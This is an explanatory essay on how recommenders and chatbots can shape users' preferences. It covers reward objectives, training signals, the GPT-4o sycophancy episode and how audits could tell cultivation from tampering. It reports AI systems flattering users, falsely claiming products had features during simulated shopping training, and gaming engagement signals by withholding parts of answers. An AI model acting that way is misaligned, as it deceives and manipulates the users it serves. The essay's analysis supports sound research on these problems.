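The simplest rule scores every step by the user's current preferences, even if those preferences would later change. Always showing Bob conspiracy theories then scores −100 per step, or −300 over three steps, while leaving him alone scores 30 in total. Training therefore does not favor converting him, however long the horizon. Designers can also simulate how preferences would develop under a policy they trust, or write a rule for how such preferences usually drift.

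Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream. It earns 1 point by taking a long path, or 10 by taking a short path that somebody is blocking, and it can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path because its objective is calculated as if the person were still standing there. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. A recommender with this kind of objective could likewise respond when Finley picks up jazz from a friend, but it would have had no reason to cause that change. It would also go on serving Bob conspiracy theories if somebody else had converted him.

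This rule interferes with teaching less than a penalty does. The system could still play Daniel difficult music if he already valued the attempt, and he might learn from it. But it would get no credit for the pleasure he took in the music a month later, so it would have no incentive to choose pieces that would teach him to enjoy it.

Removing a system's incentive to influence preferences protects people only if undirected influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but stays shut under clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live with influences from many directions. But if the articles someone finds most interesting, given their present views, are also the ones that would radicalize them, a system that picks interesting articles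 would radicalize them even without an incentive to do so.

Their own experiment shows the difficulty. They reused Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without any meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept returning to the same topics.

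The researchers treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, which in the simulation meant how often users were active, because a service can fairly earn loyalty by being good. Their method therefore did not limit changes in loyalty. In an app that trains on return visits, the same decision would leave in place the incentive to make users form a habit. In practice, nobody can observe how Finley would have reacted to this week's clips if last week's clips had not affected Finley's preferences. For effects that take more than one step, designers therefore need a simulation or extra assumptions about cause and effect.

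### Which version of the person should judge?

When a person's preferences change, a designer has to decide which of that person's ratings count. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives using the dynamic-reward model, in which a system's actions can change how a person evaluates things. R(θ, t) is how a person in cognitive state θ rates what the system does at step t. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. P₀ is a probability when the system follows a policy of doing nothing. The first seven objectives are to maximize the expected value of a formula, and the eighth is a pair of conditions.

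| Objective | Formula | Intent | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t) | Let the person living through each moment judge it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(θ_H, t) | Use hindsight, since views mature | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(θ₀, t) | Give no credit for later changes of mind | Locks in old views, and can still change people |
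| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) R(θ, t) | Follow the person's development without the system | No credit for improving on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t), with the probabilities of every path of θ the same as under inaction | Please people without altering their course | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t), one step at a time | Prevent planning around future preferences | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
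| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(θ*, t) | Judge by the right values, θ* | Somebody has to choose θ* |
| ParetoUD | Every θ rates the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other such policy is better for one θ and worse for none | Help without harming any version of the person | Often only inaction qualifies |

Several of these rules resemble existing methods. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which gives a chatbot an incentive to win the rater over by flattery. They group their own earlier penalty and the path-specific method with natural-shifts reward.

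Initial reward has two problems, though it sounds like the safest option. One is that it holds people to views they might outgrow. For example, a therapy chatbot might learn what a user named Charlie approves of and then train to earn that approval. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he was about to question them.

The other problem is that satisfying someone's present values can require changing them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, and he wouldn't mind if it made him unhappy, but he never starts on his own. His AI assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, according to his initial ratings. He hates being a poet once he becomes one, but the assistant keeps him at it because his new ratings don't count.

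### Beating inaction by everyone's lights

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal, and it tries to allow influence that nobody could object to. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when a person in state θ rates every step. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The states include every one that the system could bring about, not only those the person passes through. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD then rules out any that could be better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

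The rule permits some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade them to choose either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows the AI to persuade Taylor to take up either career.

Bob's case has no such agreement. The original Bob rates constant conspiracy videos far below inaction, so his veto rules them out. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction will often be the only policy left. Inaction always meets the rule's first condition, but in Taylor's case it fails the second, because another policy is better for everyone. Kanwal and Tran therefore slightly overstate the problem when they object that inaction always satisfies the rule, making the rule nearly useless.

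The bigger difficulty is that every version of a person the system could produce gets a veto. Grace, at eight, would have vetoed her piano lessons. Daniel wanted to learn, so his original self would agree to jazz lessons. But if some sequence of videos could have made him despise jazz, the version of him who despised it would also get a veto, even if nobody would ever show him those videos. A system with more ways of changing people therefore has more versions of them to satisfy. The veto also protects bad outcomes. If Bob could become a conspiracy theorist who hates being shown good evidence, that version of him could block a plan to show it to him.

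### Why the formulas can't tell Bob from a pupil

Suppose a pupil, Hana, dislikes algebra, loves it after one lesson, and dislikes it again if the lessons stop. Her ratings of being taught and being left alone match Bob's ratings of conspiracy videos and inaction.

The two cases then differ only in their labels. Carroll and colleagues use the case of Diana and her AI trainer, which also has the same numbers as Bob's, to argue that the structure of the model may not be enough to identify the right behaviour. Any rule that picks the best policies using only the parts of the model must give the same answer for two cases whose parts are identical. So if it's wrong to convert Bob and right to teach Hana, the rule must be wrong about at least one of them.

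With three steps, real-time and final reward lead a system to convert Bob and teach Hana. Initial, natural-shifts, constrained and myopic reward, as well as ParetoUD, lead it to do neither. Privileged reward can get both cases right, but only if a designer picks the original Bob and the Hana who loves algebra as the judges, and the numbers give no reason to choose them. The 2022 penalty and the path-specific objective have the same limitation, since a comparison with inaction or a random feed would also give the same result for Bob and Hana.

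Making the changes permanent would not distinguish the two stories. In the example, Hana's love of algebra disappears when the lessons stop, so it isn't yet an interest she can pursue without the system. A well-taught pupil would keep it. But the same mathematics describes a Hana who loves algebra for life and a Bob who is permanently converted, and few people would think better of Bob's conversion because it lasted.

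One could also deny that the cases differ. Carroll and colleagues admit that nudging Diana against her wishes may be paternalistic, and one could say the same about teaching Hana. The cautious rules would then be right in both cases, but nobody could justify Grace's lessons, or much of ordinary schooling, to the child receiving them.

A more practical objection is that a richer description would give the two cases different numbers. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on what the model leaves out. They reply that the problem would remain in practice even if a complete description existed in principle, because designers will have to learn the ratings from imperfect feedback, which could easily produce similar numbers for very different situations.

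Several kinds of added information would separate Bob from Hana:

- **Beliefs as well as tastes.** If the model recorded the two separately, designers could check the beliefs against evidence. Bob's new beliefs are false, while Hana's are true.
- **What each can do alone.** Hana can now solve equations that she couldn't solve before, with or without the system.
- **Whether the content mattered.** The technique that converted Bob might have made him believe the opposite just as easily, but a good explanation of algebra wouldn't work equally well for false algebra.
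- **Views about the change itself.** Hana might dislike algebra and still be willing to come to like it through lessons. The model only lets people rate actions, but Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that they can rate moves from one set of preferences to another.
- **Control.** The model doesn't record whether Bob or Hana could have slowed the process down or stopped it.

These additions correspond closely to the philosophers' criteria because those criteria concern how a preference changes, while the model mostly records what people like before and after the change. Someone could still invent two cases that matched on all five points but felt different, though each addition makes that harder. If two cases matched in everything that mattered, they would deserve the same verdict.

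### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran's framework, Constructive Alignment, adds some of the missing information. It represents a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, and divides preferences into layers, from passing wants to lasting values. It also separates what the algorithm does, such as choosing the next jazz clip, from the design around it, such as a streak counter. Researchers could then ask which of the two had changed the user.

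The system's task is to raise an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints. Kanwal and Tran call the constraints meta-preferences, although designers would set them, whereas Ashton and Franklin wanted systems to learn each user's own. Applied to Bob and Hana, they give mixed results:

| Constraint | What it requires | Bob's conversion | Hana's lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between the layers of a person's preferences | Could pass, if his values shift along with his viewing | Could fail early on, while she wants to stop but also wants to do well |
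| Reflective endorsement | Limited dissatisfaction when the person looks back | Passes, since the converted Bob approves | Passes, if she comes to love algebra |
| Bounded influence | Preferences that stay close to a baseline | Fails, if the baseline is inaction and the limit is tight | Fails for the same reason |
| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in the factual errors behind a person's preferences | Fails | Passes, if the teaching is accurate |
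| Empowerment under uncertainty | More care to keep options open when it is unclear what the person wants | Probably fails, if he stops considering other sources | Probably passes, since she can do more than before |

The formula for endorsement is

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

where τ is everything that happened up to time T, and θ_T is the person's preference state at that point. D_refl measures their dissatisfaction, which is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The designer chooses the limit, ε_refl. As in final reward, only the last version of the person judges, so a system could satisfy the constraint by producing someone who approves. The formula works better as one limit among several than it would as a goal, because extra approval doesn't earn the system anything once dissatisfaction is below the limit.

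Bounded influence compares the candidate policy π with a baseline policy π₀. The gap between them at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where d is some measure of distance between the preferences we would expect under each policy. The constraint has two parts:

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

B caps the total influence over the whole period. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they get from the baseline. Suppose Finley's liking for jazz would have stayed at 2 out of 10, and the app raises it to 3, 4, 5 and then 6 over four months. The gaps from the baseline are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If δ_max is 3, the fourth month breaks the rule, even though Finley's liking rose by only one point each month. To limit the speed, the rule would have to cap the change in the gap from one month to the next.

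More oddly, an interest uses up more of the budget the longer it lasts, which is the wrong way round for a rule meant to leave room for teaching. The four gaps add up to 10, which is within a budget of 12. But if Finley still likes jazz at 6 in the fifth month, that month adds another 4 and breaks the budget, even though nothing further has changed. A three-point craze that vanished after a month would have used up only 3. Designers could fix this by counting only new changes.

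Comparing averages can also hide large effects. If a policy is equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right, their expected position doesn't change, so the gap is zero. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition of influence avoids this by comparing the probabilities of every path a person might take.

Epistemic integrity is the rule that best separates Bob from Hana, using information that their ratings leave out. As written, though, it may be too strict for real teaching, because it applies to every relevant belief at every step. Teachers often give beginners a simplified account that makes some belief less accurate for a while. The rule is also little help in Finley's case, because neither a jazz obsession nor a habit of scrolling all night has to involve false beliefs.

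### Comparing a system with a human tutor

Kanwal and Tran suggest that inaction is the wrong baseline for education, and that the right one may be a human tutor. This solves the most obvious problem, which is that a baseline of inaction counts the normal effect of good teaching as part of the AI's influence. Suppose that Hana's liking for algebra would stay at 2 without lessons and reach 6 with a good tutor. If an AI system brings it to 6.5, the gap is 4.5 against inaction but only 0.5 against the tutor.

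The new baseline also reverses what counts as influence. A system that left Hana at 2 would now be 4 points from the baseline, so with a limit of 3, doing nothing would break the rule. That may be right for a school, which has a duty to teach, but it means a rule meant to limit influence would instead require it. A system that taught much better than the tutor could also break the rule.

A tutor who explains algebra well and a system that hands out badges might both bring Hana's liking to 6. The gap would then be zero, because the formula compares only pupils' final liking, not how they reached it. Designers would also have to decide which tutor to use in the comparison, since one who is paid by the lesson has some of the same incentives as an app.

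Choosing a tutor as the baseline assumes that the influence is education. That is reasonable for Hana, who is at school, but Finley never enrolled in anything. A company could defend almost any feed by comparing it with an enthusiast for whatever the feed promotes. Bob's conversion would look unremarkable if the baseline were an evening with a persuasive conspiracy theorist. The choice of baseline is a judgment that can't be derived from the mathematics, so whoever makes it has to defend it on other grounds.

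### What the designers still have to choose

Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a sketch and acknowledge its gaps. It doesn't specify how to divide preferences into layers or how to measure conflict, dissatisfaction, distance and factual error. It gives no values for the limits ε_coh (on inner conflict), ε_refl, B and δ_max, and no general rule for choosing the baseline. It also doesn't yet have a formula for empowerment as a constraint.

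What the rule permits depends on these choices. If the baseline is inaction and B is zero, bounded influence is close to the constrained objective in the 2024 paper, which rules out Hana's lessons. A large enough B allows Bob's conversion. The end date T also matters, because Grace would have judged her piano lessons differently at nine than at twenty.

How to estimate well-being is also an open question. Nobody can observe a person's true well-being, so the system has to infer it from behaviour, feedback and language. If a company inferred it from watch time, the goal would be engagement again, and only the constraints would protect the user. The company would also have a commercial interest in keeping those constraints loose.

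Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so that a tool people use briefly needs less scrutiny than one that collects data on them over years. They also warn that inaction is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences are already doing harm, as in addiction. A rule that kept a system close to that baseline would stop it from helping a compulsive user cut back on using it.

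## Training signals that might reward growing an interest

A limit on influence rules out some policies, but training still needs a signal to increase within that limit, meaning a measured quantity such as ratings or clicks. To favour cultivation, the signal would have to rise when Daniel starts to hear what the drummer is doing, but not when Bob takes up conspiracy theories. It would also have to arrive soon enough to be used in training, and still measure the same thing after months of training to increase it.

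### Time and return visits

Time is the easiest signal to collect, because every app already records it. For a chatbot, that means the length of a conversation. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early attempt to use it at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They labelled each chatbot reply in 50 million partial conversations by whether the user wrote back, and trained a small model to predict the label. The chatbot then drafted four replies to every message, and the small model picked the one it predicted was most likely to keep the conversation going.

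They also tried a second label, which was whether the user had pressed a button to get a different reply. In a 30-day live test, they gave each version to a separate group of new users and compared it with a chatbot that had no small model:

| What the small model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
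| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. There was a similar conflict in the data from Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the people who had the longest conversations with Zo came back for fewer of them, although this is only a correlation. Conversation length also depends on things other than content, such as reply speed. When Chai delayed its replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

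Return visits look like the better of the two signals, and Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to extract people's actual benefit from them. In their model, every past session makes another visit more likely in two ways. The moreish part of the session has a strong effect that fades quickly, and the useful part has a weaker effect that lasts. With the settings from their simulations, the model is roughly:

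visit rate = base rate + Σ (m × 4e^(−4t) + u × e^(−t))

The sum runs over past sessions, t is the time since each one, and m and u are how moreish and how useful that session was. If m and u are equal, the moreish effect is four times as strong as the useful effect at first, but only a fifth as strong after one unit of time. So people who come back much later are probably coming back for something useful.

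Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data on when users return will separate the two effects. In their simulations, recommending by estimated usefulness gave the user the most benefit possible, while recommending for engagement gave about half as much once moreish and useful content diverged slightly. But they used about a million sessions to learn about one simulated user, so a company would have to pool data from many real users.

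The method also depends on impulses fading quickly. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of the model, and their estimates became very poor when both effects faded at the same rate. The urges that Robinson and Berridge describe can last for years, and this method would count them as usefulness. It would also give the wrong result for the physics student who skips a session at XLAB for an online discussion about CD players. The researchers reply that benefit and long-term retention tend to go together. That is probably true of users on average, but it is least likely to hold for the two groups that matter most here, people who can't stop and people who have moved on.

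Both signals are easy to game. A chatbot can lengthen conversations by holding back half of each answer, and an app can get more return visits with notifications and streaks.

### Ratings on the spot

A thumbs-up or star rating measures how someone feels about a reply just after reading it. Ratings arrive within seconds, so they are easy to train on, but they contain less information than they seem to. Chai asked for ratings on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Training the small model to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Training it to predict ratings of at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9 or 10%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies helped more than seeking out favourites.

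The obvious way to game such ratings is flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI believes its main reward signal had been keeping flattery in check, and that the update's changes, including the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened that signal's influence. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also sometimes made the flattery worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

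Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the results looked good in automated tests, none of which tracked sycophancy, and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions. The trial judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much the same measure that had helped to train it, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's personality, even when such trials look good.

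An outside commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, argues that feedback from thumbs or user trials will push sycophancy to an absurd level. That seems too strong, because other signals can hold it back, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Apart from flattery, though, on-the-spot ratings can penalize experiences that help an interest grow, such as Daniel's first jazz concert, which he would have given a thumbs-down.

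### Ratings in hindsight

A later rating could take account of how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice immediately is really rating their own forecast of what will follow from it. In simplified form:

rating on the spot = benefit expected, given what the user now believes

rating in hindsight = benefit expected, given what is likely to happen

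A chatbot can raise the first by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise the second only by giving advice that turns out well.

The researchers tested this with shopping advice. One language model played a customer who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot which products had it. In ordinary training, the customer judged the chatbot's service right after deciding what to buy. In hindsight training, the customer first learned how the purchase had turned out, which the language model simulated. With ordinary training, satisfaction kept rising while the customers' real benefit fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight training, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

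Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the two kinds of chatbot. Participants rated them almost equally at first, at 3.74 out of 5 for the ordinary chatbot and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight. After they learned whether the product met their requirement, the ordinary chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the ordinary chatbot and 23% with the other. These differences are large, though the shopping was simulated and the researchers had prepared the chatbots' replies in advance.

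The method is harder to apply to interests. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution, and the customer wants 8K both before and after the conversation. But a system that changes Bob's interests also changes the judgment he will use to rate it. A simulation doesn't help, because it would have to predict how Finley will feel after a year of jazz videos, and an accurate prediction would include the videos' effect on Finley's judgment.

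A company could ask real users after three months, but few would answer, and hardly any of those who had left would. It could then train a model to predict the later answers from behaviour on the day, as Pinterest did with return visits, and use the predictions as a reward. Since regret is the more informative answer, deducting reward for regret would be safer than adding reward for satisfaction.

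### Stated intentions

People can also say beforehand what they want. For example, someone might tell a video app that they want to understand jazz better and be in bed by eleven. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) is one attempt to let people control recommenders in ordinary language. For training, a language model could score each session by how well it served the stated aim. The score would be ready the same evening, and it would go down if the videos kept the person up until one, even if they watched many of them.

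Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems should work from richer descriptions of what people care about and why. Records of what people choose mix their values with social pressure, passing fads and addiction, and a ranking of options doesn't show which is which. In one example, an assistant works out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They concede that this work is still mostly theoretical.

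Stated aims are often vague, and some people state the aims they think they should have. Finley could hardly have asked for jazz. A system that served only the aims people first stated would also hold them to views they might outgrow, which is also a problem with using initial reward.

A system could game this signal by steering people towards aims that are easy to meet. A chatbot that helps someone put their aim into words would have many chances to do this. Designers could reduce the problem by letting people revise their aims at any time and giving the system no credit for aims it had suggested.

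### Learning progress

The researcher Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues developed a signal for robots that suits teaching well. They rewarded a robot for getting better at predicting what would happen, so it lost interest in things it could already predict and also in things that were too random to learn. In 2015, Benjamin Clément, Oudeyer and two colleagues used the same idea to choose exercises for schoolchildren aged seven and eight who were learning to work with numbers and money. Their program estimates a child's progress on each type of exercise from the most recent attempts:

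learning progress = share correct in the later half − share correct in the earlier half

Suppose a child got one of four exercises of the same type right and then three of the next four. Progress is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the program will tend to offer more of that type. If the child got all eight right, or all eight wrong, progress is zero and the program will tend to move on. In a later trial with 265 children, Clément and colleagues found that the program improved learning compared with a hand-designed sequence. Children who could also choose some features unrelated to difficulty were more motivated.

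Only this signal has a built-in stopping point, because the system gets no reward for more of an exercise the child has mastered. Watch time, by contrast, rewards the hundredth clip as much as the first. However, a score from eight attempts is noisy, since one lucky guess changes it by 0.25.

A system could game the signal by setting unfairly hard questions first and easy ones later, or by drilling pupils on the questions that will be counted. If it helps during the test, it could also supply the answers. Pupils would therefore have to take the test without the system, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and answer questions the system hadn't seen.

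Progress also isn't the same as interest. A pupil can get steadily better at algebra and hate it, as many do.

### The user's own questions and later choices

The questions people ask unprompted are a promising training signal for chatbots. A language model could read a conversation and count the questions that build on earlier answers. This count would be available immediately, but curious questions are hard to distinguish from confused ones. Someone who asks why a drummer plays behind the beat may be fascinated, or may not have understood the last explanation.

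Training on the count would reward a chatbot for leaving gaps in its answers. The chatbot might also learn to lead people down the "epistemic rabbit holes" that some heavy users report. Excluding questions that a good answer would have covered, or that the chatbot had suggested, would remove the easiest ways to inflate the count.

Breadth is another candidate, on the grounds that people who still use several options are less likely to be stuck on one. Researchers often measure it as entropy, which is higher when choices are spread more evenly. Someone who divides their listening equally among four genres scores 2 bits, and someone who plays only jazz scores 0. But the score also falls when someone gives up three genres out of a deep love for the fourth, and a feed can raise it by spreading its recommendations across more genres.

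Breadth needn't conflict with engagement, either. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) describes simulated users who browse more and come back sooner when their recommendations are varied, at least up to a point. That response was built into the simulation, and the system learned to exploit it. A company might therefore vary its recommendations to keep people using its product. It is more useful to monitor breadth for a sudden narrowing than to maximize it.

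### Activity that continues without the system

A company could also base the reward on what people do outside the app, such as going to concerts or practising an instrument. It would mostly have to ask them, because few would want the app to track them there.

The answers would come months later, too late to use for rewarding individual clips, but they could help a company choose between versions of its system. The company could randomly assign new users to two versions and ask both groups, six months later, what they had read, played or attended on their own. If only 5% had done anything, as in Contractor and Reyes's study, a trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 6%. A popular app could run a trial that large more easily than a university could. Chai used groups of 10,000 for its retention tests.

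A system could game this signal by pushing people towards outings that are easy to count, such as concerts run by the company's partners. It could also score well while influencing people badly. For example, it might lead Bob to start going to conspiracy theorists' meetings, and he would look just as independent as Finley does at a jazz club.

| Signal | What it measures | Delay and noise | A way to game it | When a user no longer needs the system |
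|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time or conversation length | How long people stay | None; mixes value with impulse | Hold back half the answer | Falls |
| Return visits | Whether people come back | Days or weeks; many possible causes | Notifications and streaks | Falls |
| Ratings on the spot | How a reply feels | Seconds; few ratings, mostly high | Flattery | Stops |
| Ratings in hindsight | Whether people are glad afterwards | Months, unless simulated; misses those who left | Make people content with what they got | Can stay high |
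| Stated intentions | Whether use served an earlier aim | Hours; aims are vague or missing | Suggest easy aims | Rises, if that was the aim |
| Learning progress | Improvement on a task | Minutes or weeks; jumpy | Start with unfairly hard questions | Drops to zero |
| The user's own questions | Curiosity | None; looks like confusion | Leave gaps in answers | Falls |
| Breadth of later choices | How many options people still use | Weeks; penalizes deep interests | Scatter the recommendations | Falls, if only choices in the app count |
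| Activity elsewhere | Whether people carry on alone | Months; rare and self-reported | Promote outings that are easy to count | Stays high |

Only the last signal rewards independence for everyone, though stated intentions reward it for people who ask for it. Even a perfect measure of benefit can discourage independence if a company maximizes its total across visits. Agarwal and colleagues point out that such a platform might prefer a fairly useful but moreish item to the most useful one, because the moreish item brings people back more often.

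A combination of signals would be harder to game than any one alone. Developers could routinely reward the system for users' learning progress on tests taken without it, penalize it for users' regret, and use their activity outside the system to decide which version to keep. If the test writers knew the subject, Bob's conversion would then bring the system little reward unless he was learning something true.

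### What developers say they optimize

No major chatbot developer has announced a scheme like that, but several have published aims that point towards it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should avoid encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while caring about their other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is.

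These aims resemble stated intentions combined with a hindsight test, and they share the weakness of both, since a long relationship with a chatbot could affect what a person endorses. Training also has to produce a model that follows them. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes the constitution as a crucial part of training but acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The constitution describes good reliance but doesn't give a way to measure it.

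OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people did what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. It also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. When it announced advertising in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it repeated that it doesn't optimize for time spent.

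A company can keep that promise and still optimize for return visits. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over the advertisements in February 2026, suspects OpenAI of something like this. She doesn't object to advertising in itself, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. But in an essay for *The New York Times* she pointed to reporting that OpenAI already optimizes for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering, according to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*. The reporting she cites is second-hand evidence about OpenAI's training, and the company's own statement shows only that it tracks daily active users.

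OpenAI also began suggesting breaks during long sessions in August 2025. Breaks could help it identify people who have already had enough, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. But *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), which models users whose interest declines during long sessions, uses breaks to keep them engaged over the long term.

OpenAI's research on attachment shows that a company's aims can have little part in its decision to launch a model. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, in The New York Times, reports that testers of a humanlike voice mode told the chatbot "I'll miss you" in 2024, and that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. But when the sycophantic update came up for approval in spring 2025, OpenAI still hadn't made its work on emotional reliance part of model approval.

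An internal Microsoft plan directly contradicted the company's stated aim. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* revealed a strategy document for Scout, an assistant built into the company's office software. The first of three phases was to "make people addicted", partly by building tools that would make them depend on Scout every day. According to the document, two executives, including Omar Shahine, who leads Scout, wrote it with AI and checked every sentence.

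Two days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that this was "absolutely a non goal" and that he wasn't sure who was writing such nonsense, according to 404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI*. A spokesperson said the company wanted to give people time back. "Addicted" may have been office slang for "keen", and the reporting doesn't show that Microsoft trained Scout to create dependence. But Battelle (2026), in *Should AI Be Addictive?*, notes that Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies, so selling advertisements can't be the only reason for wanting daily dependence.

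### What a firm paid by usage would lose

A firm that earned money from each visit would usually earn less if it taught people to manage alone, though perhaps not at first. In an invented example, a music app has two versions. The first holds people's attention for 20 visits a month until they tire of it and quit after a year. The second teaches people about music, and they visit 30 times a month for three months, while they need a lot of help, and then 5 times a month to look up recordings.

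| Months since joining | Total visits, holding version | Total visits, teaching version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 90 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 240 | 135 |
| 33 | 240 | 240 |

A three-month trial would favour teaching, but a one-year trial would favour holding, with teaching losing the firm 44% of its visits. Teaching would catch up only after nearly three years, and would never catch up if the taught users left for good after month three.

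A flat monthly fee could favor the teaching version. By month 33, the teaching version would have collected 33 payments and the holding version 12, provided that people thought five visits a month worth paying for. This gives some support to OpenAI's argument that subscriptions align its goals with its users'. But a subscriber who needs no more help will cancel, so a firm that depends on subscriptions still has a reason to prevent that.

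Advertising brings the firm closer to the first case. Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, so the firm has less to sell when a person asks fewer questions. Free users can turn off ads in exchange for less free use, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

A school or employer that buys a tutoring app could also tie part of the fee to how well pupils or staff do on a test they take without it. The firm would then earn more by helping users do well without the app, and it would have a reason to measure whether they can, which apps paid by the visit rarely do.

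## How an audit could tell cultivation from tampering

A firm paid per visit has little reason to find out whether its users can manage without it, so an outside auditor may have to. The auditor would need records of what training rewarded, tests of how the system behaves, and measurements of what happens to users. None of these is enough alone, because cultivation depends on what users can do afterwards, while tampering depends on why the system influenced them.

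### What training rewarded

An auditor could begin by checking which signals go into the reward, how much each counts, and how many future steps it includes. The auditor could then look at how the company chooses between versions, since a model that learns only from the next click may still have been launched because it brought the most people back. The audit should also cover rejected versions. If the company dropped one that users preferred but used less, that is good evidence that it was optimizing for usage.

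To test whether the reward led the system to change people, which documents can't show, the company could train a second version that gets no reward from changing anyone, using something like Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective. For example, this version's reward could score each clip by an estimate of what the user would have thought of it on the day they joined. If it recommends jazz to newcomers about as often as the real system does, the real system probably isn't promoting jazz for its effect on their tastes. If it recommends jazz much less often, the real system probably is promoting jazz for that effect.

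The twin will be imperfect, since nobody knows exactly what Finley would have thought of a saxophone solo on day one. A system that played people difficult music because they would learn to enjoy it would also differ from its twin. So the auditor would have to check whether anything in the reward depends on the user's reasons or on what is good for them, such as progress on a test or regret months later. If nothing in it does, and the twin behaves very differently, the case for tampering is strong.

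### How the system behaves

Auditors can learn a lot from test accounts without involving real users. They could set up two accounts with the same jazz history, have one start searching for local concerts, and see whether the app helps with the search or fills the feed with more clips. With a chatbot, they could ask the same question with and without hints that the user is lonely or relies heavily on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues' chatbot treated a vulnerable 2% of users differently, yet it passed standard tests that lacked such details.

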